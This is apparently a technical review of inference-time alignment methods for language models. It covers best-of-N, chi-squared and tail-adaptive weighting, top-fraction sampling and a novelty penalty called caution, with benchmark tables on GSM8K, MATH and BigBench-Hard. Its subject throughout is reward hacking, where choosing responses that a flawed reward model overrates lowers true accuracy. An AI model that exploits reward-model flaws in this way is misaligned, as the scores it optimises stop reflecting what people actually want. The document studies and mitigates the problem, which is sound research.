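This is rejection sampling. In the four-candidate example, M is 4.5, so the decoder accepts the top response 78% of the times it is drawn and the next one 11% of the times it is drawn. If the decoder rejects all N draws, the published algorithm draws one more sample and returns it without screening.

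The decoder accepts about one draw in M, and M is at most 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, it therefore needs at most about 11 draws on average, and 4.5 in the four-candidate example. Rejection sampling from the exponential rule can need as many as e^(1/β) draws, or about 22,000 for the same β.

With enough samples for a given β, the regret is at most a constant times

ε√C(π\*) + β × C(π\*) + ε²/β

Setting β = ε/√C(π\*) makes all three terms equal to ε√C(π\*), which matches the unavoidable regret up to a constant factor. The bound doesn't depend on N, so extra samples cannot push the regret above it. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity, although performance can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee.

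The ideal β also depends on ε and C(π\*), which are unknown and vary by prompt. The method uses one overall setting, which developers still have to tune, rather than an error estimate for each response.

### Results with up to 8,192 samples

The main tests used GSM8K, the MATH competition problems, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each base model generated about 20,000 responses per question, and Huang and colleagues ran both decoders on 50 random subsets of these responses. Four reward models, with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, guided the selection.

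On GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while its proxy reward kept rising. With a tuned β, InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose steadily and its proxy reward levelled off. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base model with a budget of 8,192 samples. Each cell lists InferenceTimePessimism first, then best-of-N.

| Base model and task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
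|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.9, −5.6 | 5.6, 4.1 | 12.0, 12.1 | 12.4, 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −0.7, −5.6 | 14.3, 7.6 | 24.5, 25.4 | 21.1, 16.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.4, 3.3 | 18.4, 15.4 | 41.5, 41.7 | 26.7, 21.7 |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | 0.3, −3.1 | 1.3, 1.2 | 5.4, 5.7 | 4.8, 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Small, MMLU | −2.2, −3.7 | 7.6, 5.7 | 14.5, 14.1 | 6.7, 8.3 |
| Phi-3-Small, MATH | −1.9, −4.9 | 9.9, 5.3 | 20.2, 20.0 | 12.7, 8.4 |
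| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.2, −12.1 | 25.4, 22.5 | 57.3, 58.3 | 53.2, 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.3, −1.7 | 14.6, 12.7 | 35.0, 37.4 | 24.6, 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10.3, −20.1 | 46.2, 47.5 | 129.6, 133.1 | 91.4, 102.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | 5.2, −4.4 | 14.4, 11.5 | 27.5, 27.4 | 29.7, 30.5 |
| Llama-3-3B, MMLU | 16.8, 16.8 | 21.8, 20.5 | 46.6, 44.1 | 46.9, 52.9 |

InferenceTimePessimism does better than best-of-N in 28 of the 44 comparisons, but most of the differences are within the margin of error. If the errors of the two methods are independent, only six differences exceed two standard errors. Five are gains with OASST, where best-of-N did worse than no guidance. The sixth is a loss of more than ten points with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM on GSM8K. With a small enough β, the method returns the response with the highest reward, as best-of-N does, so the loss suggests that the β values tested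 were not low enough.

The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but kept best-of-N at 8,192 samples. They report that best-of-N performed about as well when N was well tuned. In practice, the new method therefore protects against choosing an N that is far too large, but it requires choosing β.

Their theory may explain the ties. On these tasks an answer is either right or wrong. A comparator that gives only right answers, in the base model's proportions, has the same probability ratio to the base model on every right answer. Average and uniform coverage are then equal, and tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal when they are. They expect the methods to differ more on tasks with finer grades, such as proofs marked for correctness throughout, but have not tested this. A test on 128 general instructions was too noisy to distinguish the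 methods.

### Choosing between the rules for each prompt

Whether the linear or the exponential rule is better for a rare high-scoring response depends on whether the score is right. Best-of-Tails, the decoder that adjusts its selection to how scores bunch near the maximum, moves between the two rules one prompt at a time. Hsu and colleagues do this with the Tsallis divergence, a family of penalties with a parameter α:

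D_α = ( average under π of (π/π₀)^(α−1) − 1 ) / (α − 1)

At α = 2 this is C(π) − 1, twice the chi-squared penalty above, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. The corresponding weight for a response with reward r is

( 1 + (α − 1) × w × r )^(1/(α−1))

At w = 10, a response with reward 1 gets 11 times the weight of one with reward 0 if α = 2, 36 times if α = 1.5, and about 22,000 times as α approaches 1.

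The decoder sets α with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It sorts the N scores, takes the K highest, where K is about √N, and measures each one's gap from the maximum possible score of 1. The estimate κ is the average logarithm of the next response's gap divided by each of these gaps. Suppose K = 2 and the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so κ is the average of log 4 and log 2, about 1.04. If the scores are 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60, κ is only 0.04. Then

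α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a constant. With κ₀ = 1, the first prompt gets α = 1.51 and the second gets 1.04, close to the exponential rule. Hsu and colleagues call a tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many responses score near the maximum.

In most of their tests, they set κ₀ to the median of κ over all the prompts. Half the prompts therefore get an α above 1.5, no matter how good the reward model is. Selection would be cautious on that half even if the reward model were right on every prompt.

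### How well the tail predicts the right rule

Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-N, soft best-of-N and the linear rule, using up to 1,024 samples. They used the same three kinds of question and the same four reward models as Huang and colleagues, with three base models. They also tested the methods on open-ended instructions from AlpacaFarm, using AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N tended to lose true reward at large N, while the linear rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails did better than all three with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH. It matched best-of-N with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM on MMLU, and came close to the linear rule with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM on GSM8K. The paper shows the results as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

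The linear rule in this comparison may be weaker than InferenceTimePessimism, because the formula Hsu and colleagues give for the linear rule has no cut-off t. On the four candidates above, weights of 1 + 10r give selection chances of 36%, 25%, 21% and 18%, whereas the rule with a cut-off gives 87.5%, 12.5%, 0% and 0%. Without the cut-off, even a very large w only makes the chances proportional to the rewards. If the experiments used that formula, it could explain why the linear rule levelled off so early.

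The theoretical case for caution under heavy tails is also weaker than it looks. It rests on a regret bound that multiplies ε by √C(π), where C(π) is calculated from a simple model of how scores bunch near the maximum. For the exponential rule with w = 10 and κ = 10, where 79% of responses score above 0.9, Hsu and colleagues' approximation puts √C(π) at 3.5, but the exact value in their model is 1.11. With exact values and plenty of samples, their bound favours the exponential rule unless the reward model's typical error exceeds about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

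The experiments could still reflect a real link between the tail and reward errors, but the theory doesn't establish one. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for α is a heuristic, and that the tail estimate is noisy below about 50 samples and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters.

### Measuring success by win rate

Adam Block, one of Huang's co-authors, later reconsidered the verdict on best-of-N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that it depends on measuring success by average true reward. Where the only evidence is people's preferences between pairs, nobody observes a numerical true reward, and multiplying a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error without changing any choice best-of-N makes. They therefore change both measures:

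| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
| Reward error | Average squared error | Share of response pairs in the wrong order |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall short of the ideal rate | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

The win rate against the base model is the average true rank of the output. Using it as the goal therefore ignores the size of differences in true reward, just as rank calibration ignores the size of differences in proxy reward. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a complete proof and has a true reward of 1, while the rest have true rewards of at most 0.1. A decoder that always returns a complete proof has a win rate of 0.9995. Always returning the best incomplete proof instead lowers the win rate only to 0.999,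 although the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.1.

The cases where Huang and colleagues find that best-of-N does badly depend on rare responses with large differences in reward. Such responses barely affect the win rate, so the two results don't contradict each other. Average true reward is the better goal when a rare excellent answer is worth much more than a good one and someone can measure the difference, while win rate is better when the only available judgement is which of two responses people prefer.

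For tasks with right and wrong answers, maximising the win rate against the base model also maximises accuracy. If the base model is right with probability p and the decoder with probability q, the win rate is ½ + (q − p)/2, which rises with q. Both theories therefore predict that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal on the maths problems, and the experiments found that it was.

Let e be the share of pairs the reward model puts in the wrong order. Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate under best-of-N is at most N × e × log(1/e), plus a term for good responses that are too rare to find with N samples. With e = 0.001 and N = 10, the first term is 0.07. But the reward model in the ARGS experiments disagreed with human labels on about a quarter of pairs. At e = 0.25, the first term exceeds 1 at N = 3, so the theorem gives no guarantee for such a reward model. The theorem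 shows how the shortfall scales, but a developer can't use it to determine which N is safe.

### Drawing from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as N grows. It draws N responses, keeps the N/M with the highest proxy reward, and returns one of them at random. With N = 100 and M = 5, it picks one of the top 20.

This rule follows from penalizing any probability above M times the base model's. If the penalty is severe enough, it outweighs any reward gained by exceeding that limit. The highest proxy reward then comes from raising the top 1/M of responses to exactly M times their original probability and dropping the rest. Extra samples only help identify that top fraction more precisely, so N can be as large as the compute budget allows.

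The earlier example, where the true reward at proxy rank u was u − 0.8u²⁰, lets us compare the rules, each at its best setting and with plenty of samples. The exponential and linear rules here use ranks as rewards.

| Rule | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | tuned w | 0.657 |
| Best-of-N | N = 5 | 0.673 |
| Linear weights | β = 0.09 | 0.698 |
| Top fraction | M = 3.6 | 0.724 |

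The top-fraction rule performs best because the reward model's mistakes lie at the highest ranks, and this rule gives those ranks no more weight than the rest of the top 28%. But M still needs tuning, since at M = 100 the average true reward is 0.270, below the 0.323 of best-of-100. The guarantee against hacking applies only when N increases and M stays fixed.

### When the linear rule fails on win rate

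Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule's shortfall in win rate can be arbitrarily many times larger than the top-fraction rule's, even with the best β. As an invented example, suppose the reward model gives a score of 1 to the worst 0.1% of responses. It ranks the rest correctly, but their scores all lie between 0 and 0.01. With a large β, the chi-squared rule hardly distinguishes among these ordinary responses, while with a small β it gives far too much weight to the misjudged ones. Its win rate never exceeds 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the base model. Best-of-31 reaches 0.94, and the top-fraction rule with M = 22 reaches 0.96.

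The cause is the scale of the scores, not the chi-squared penalty itself. If the decoder replaces the scores with ranks before applying the linear rule, its best win rate in this example rises to 0.95. A developer who wants the linear rule's protection and has a reward model trained on preferences should therefore consider calibrating its scores first.

Sriraman and Block's paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how the top-fraction rule performs with real reward models. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever a developer can tune N. Their guarantees also extend to win rates against another model, such as a strong commercial one, but the error term is multiplied by a factor L, the largest ratio between that model's probability for a response and the base model's. For long answers from two quite different models, L could be enormous.

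## Marking down responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model

The linear, exponential and top-fraction rules can make the decoder return a badly overrated response less often, but they can't lower its rank. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, change the ranking with a method called caution, which lowers a response's score if the reward model's internal representation of it is hard to predict from ordinary responses. The decoder then returns the response with the highest corrected score.

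### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where it was used to reward unfamiliarity instead of penalizing it. An agent learning a video game may need hundreds of correct moves before it scores a point, so developers add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) computes this bonus with two networks. The target network has random weights that never change and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for screens the agent has already seen. Neural networks usually predict better on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests a new kind of screen. An agent with this error as its only reward still found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where points are very rare.

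Burda and colleagues also tested the signal on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on images of zeros mixed with a varying number of images of one other digit. The more images of that digit a predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new ones.

Prediction errors can also occur because the target varies randomly, the predictor is too simple to copy it, or training stops before reaching the best fit. Random network distillation avoids the random variation by keeping the target fixed, and it lets the developer choose a predictor flexible enough to copy the target.

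### Predicting the reward model's features

Caution replaces the random target with part of the reward model:

1. Take the first ten layers of the frozen reward model as the target. Their output for a response y is a list of features, h(y).
2. Have the base model write ordinary responses to a set of training prompts. Yu and colleagues use up to 5,000 examples from the training set of GSM8K, the school maths problems.
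3. Train a small predictor network P to reproduce h(y) on these responses.
4. For each new response, compute the error e(y) = ‖P(y) − h(y)‖², the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
5. Rescale rewards and errors to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a separate set of responses.
6. Return the candidate with the highest r(y) − λ × e(y).

Training needs no preference labels or correct answers, because the base model generates the responses and the reward model supplies the features to predict. But it needs access to the reward model's hidden states, which a commercial service may not provide.

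This method adds little computation compared with an ensemble, because scoring a response already produces the target features and the decoder only has to run the predictor as well. Yu and colleagues estimate that computing the error takes about as much computation as the reward itself. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough for training.

Yu and colleagues describe the corrected score as a lower confidence bound, but the error isn't measured in units of reward. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the same point about the original method, whose error is a distance with no fixed scale. An error two standard deviations above average doesn't imply any particular uncertainty in the reward, so the developer has to tune λ.

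The error also measures familiarity only indirectly. Yu and colleagues train the predictor on the base model's responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. If the two differ, the reward model may score a response wrongly even when the predictor's error is low.

### Accuracy with up to 512 samples

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model, with N candidates per problem, where N ranged from 1 to 512. They tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of which are not mathematical. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K responses. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

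| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus error (caution) | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Lowest error alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues also report a 15.5% gain over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares caution at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the gain is 13.4%, or 9.6 points.

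On BigBench-Hard, caution still lost 7.5 points between its peak and N = 512, so the penalty reduced reward hacking without stopping it.

### Why ignoring the reward worked better

On the two harder benchmarks, the decoder did best when it ignored the reward and returned the most familiar response. Its lead on MATH-500 is under two points, but its lead on BigBench-Hard is far too large to be noise. The reward model's peak is its best accuracy at any N from 1 upwards, so a single sample was right at most about 17% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 512 responses therefore made the answers about as bad as they could be. Yu and colleagues explain that on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model relies on superficial signs of quality, such as long step-by-step explanations.

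The size of the collapse suggests that the chosen responses don't state an answer in the form the grader expects. Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would be right far more than 1.7% of the time. The MATH-500 figures are also low, given that Park and colleagues measured 22.6% for single samples from a Llama-3.2 model with only 1 billion parameters.

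The published examples fit this explanation. The GSM8K prompt asks the model to end with a line containing four hash signs and the number. Yu and colleagues show three wrong responses that earned high rewards, and all three lack this line. In one, the base model reads "a total of 50 birds" over two days as 50 birds on each day and gets an average of 64.29 instead of 40. Their three examples of correct responses that caution favours all have the line. They also say that most responses to easy problems contain the right answer but some ignore the required format, and that the penalty alone filters those out.

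Part of caution's benefit may therefore come from detecting a missing final line. This is still useful, since the reward model failed to detect the fault and the predictor did so without being explicitly trained to. But a developer could filter out such responses with one line of code. Running best-of-N on the remaining candidates would show how much caution adds beyond this filter, but the published comparisons don't include this test.

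### How heavy the penalty has to be

Yu and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty on GSM8K and repeated the test with random features as the target, as in the original method. They label the weight λ, but their row for λ = 1 is the penalty alone, which r − λe can't produce. The weight in this test is evidently a mixing share s, with

score = (1 − s) × reward − s × error

This gives the same ranking as r − λe, where λ = s/(1 − s). The second column shows λ, and the other columns again give peak accuracy, then accuracy at N = 512.

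| Share s | Equivalent λ | Reward model's features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.9 → 71.2 | 78.9 → 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5 → 72.5 | 78.7 → 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3 → 76.0 | 78.5 → 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5 → 80.2 | 78.4 → 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1 → 81.0 | 78.1 → 74.9 |
| 1 | error alone | 81.3 → 79.8 | 77.0 → 72.9 |

The appendix gives the setting for the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main result, a fall from 82.6 to 81.1, is close to the row for 0.8 and far from the row for 0.2.

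When the error has a share of 0.8, one standard deviation of extra error cancels four standard deviations of reward. If rewards are roughly normal, the best of 512 candidates is only about three standard deviations above the average, so the choice depends mostly on familiarity, and the reward separates responses that are about equally familiar. Using the reward along with the error improved accuracy on GSM8K by only about one point over using the error alone.

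Random features reduced the loss at N = 512 by up to 3.7 points but never raised the peak. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target has to represent properties that matter for the task. A random network can make a response look unusual for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### A predictor that is too good

A predictor that reproduced the target perfectly on every input would give no signal. Burda and colleagues argued from their digit test that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) still lists loss of signal as a serious drawback of the original method, because the signal fades as the predictor adapts.

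Yu and colleagues found some evidence of the problem. Predictors with the same structure as the reward model's layers had a training loss of about 0.13 and an accuracy at N = 512 of 78.4% or 80.2%, depending on the version. Simpler predictors had about twice the loss, 0.24 to 0.28, but reached accuracies of 81.3% to 82.2%. Among the simpler predictors, though, the one with the lowest loss had the highest accuracy at N = 512. A developer therefore can't choose a predictor by training loss alone and needs some graded answers to compare versions.

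Deeper features also seemed to help. On 100 problems with 100 responses each, final accuracy rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten, though this is a difference of only seven problems.

These results make the error harder to interpret. When the predictor is simpler than the target, some errors arise because the features are complicated rather than because the response is unusual. A long or intricate solution could therefore receive a penalty even if it is not unusual.

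### The linear case

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector of features drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is a linear function of the features in a familiar subspace V. The learned reward equals the true reward plus a spurious linear term that depends on features outside V.

In this setting, best-of-N obtains a fixed share of the highest true reward among the candidates, on average:

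1 / √(1 + ρ²)

where ρ is the standard deviation of the spurious term divided by that of the true reward. The share is 71% at ρ = 1 and 32% at ρ = 3.

Suppose the target and the predictor are both linear, with random starting weights, and the predictor trains only on responses inside V. Training makes it match the target on V and leaves its weights for all other directions unchanged. The remaining error depends only on the part of a response outside V, and with enough output features it is nearly proportional to the squared length of that part. Call the length D. (The theorem subtracts a multiple of D, while the experiments subtract the squared error.)

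If λ is large enough, λD is always at least as large as the spurious term, so the corrected score never exceeds the true reward. The chosen response has the highest corrected score, so its true reward is at least the corrected score of the truly best candidate, which equals that candidate's true reward plus its spurious term minus λD. This spurious term averages zero if features inside and outside V vary independently. On average, caution therefore falls short of the best candidate's true reward by at most λ times the average of D, however large N is. Since the best true reward among N candidates grows like √(2 log N), the fraction of it that caution achieves approaches 100% as N grows.

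That limit can require a very large number of samples. Suppose the true reward and each of ten unfamiliar features have a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious term equals one of those features. The shortfall is then at most 3.1, and this guarantee beats best-of-N only beyond 10²⁴ samples. Caution may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it does at N = 512.

The theorem also doesn't account for the fall in accuracy as N grew in the experiments. In its linear setting, best-of-N's true reward keeps rising with N, only more slowly than it could. And it assumes that the predictor trains only on responses that lie entirely inside V, although the base model writes others too. The real predictor trains on the base model's own samples. A linear predictor trained that way would eventually learn every direction the base model uses and have zero error on all candidates.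 In practice, the method therefore depends on the predictor learning common responses better than rare ones, which the theorem doesn't analyse.

### Is limiting distance too conservative?

Yu and colleagues present caution as an alternative to InferenceTimePessimism, the chi-squared rule. They call that rule overly conservative, arguing that it restrains all unlikely responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Block is a co-author of both papers.

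A calculation supports part of this argument. Returning the most familiar of 512 responses moves the output as far from the base model as returning the highest-scoring one, a KL divergence of about 5.2. A strict limit on KL divergence would rule out both methods, but on BigBench-Hard the most familiar response was correct 22.1% of the time and the highest-scoring one 1.7%.

The experimental evidence that the chi-squared rule is too cautious is weaker. How cautious the rule is depends on β. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues compared caution with the chi-squared rule, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, and found caution the most resistant to decline. Combining caution with any of the others was about as stable as caution alone. But they show these results only as curves and don't list β among their settings, so a better-tuned chi-squared rule might have come closer.

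Hsu and colleagues also saw the chi-squared rule level off early, perhaps because their formula has no cut-off. Sriraman and Block read the original experiments as showing that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-squared rule, in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. Their own top-fraction rule, which also limits distance from the base model, is close to optimal for win rate. These findings are evidence against particular forms and settings of the limit rather than limiting distance in general.

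Caution has the different advantage of using information the reward doesn't contain. A rule based only on the reward's ranking can at best find the part of that ranking where answers are most often right. If a reward model ranks badly formatted answers first, a second signal can move better ones ahead of them. Caution is hardly less conservative, though, when one standard deviation of unfamiliarity counts for more than three standard deviations of reward.

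### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

Suppose a wrong but ordinary solution has a reward of 0.5 and an error of −0.5, and a correct but unusual solution has a reward of 2.5 and an error of 1. If the error's share of the score is 0.8, the ordinary solution scores 0.5 and the unusual one scores −0.3. The unusual solution would need a reward above 6.5 to win. At a share of 0.2, it wins by 1.8 to 0.5, but that setting barely reduced reward hacking on GSM8K.

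Preferring ordinary responses is sensible when the base model is usually right, as it is on GSM8K, but an ordinary response is likely to be wrong if the base model usually is. On MATH-500, the most familiar response was marked wrong on more than 86% of problems, even at the best N. There may be a better answer among the 512 responses, but a strong penalty for unfamiliarity makes the decoder less likely to choose it if it looks unlike the rest.

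The reward model can also overrate familiar responses. The predictor trains on both right and wrong answers, so mistakes the base model makes often will be familiar too. If the base model regularly misread totals as daily counts, as in the bird problem, a response with that mistake and a correctly formatted last line could have a low prediction error and avoid being marked down. Similarly, if 8% of 5,000 training responses were lists, the predictor would see 400 of them, and marking down unfamiliar responses would do little to correct a reward model that favoured lists.

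Caution is therefore most useful against rare responses that the reward model overrates. It can flag such a response even when every model in an ensemble would give it the same wrong score. Yu and colleagues expect it to work for safety and alignment tasks too, but they tested it only on three benchmarks whose answers a program can check. For a poem or a joke, a heavy penalty on unfamiliarity would favour clichés, and a developer would need human ratings to find a lighter penalty that still prevents reward hacking.
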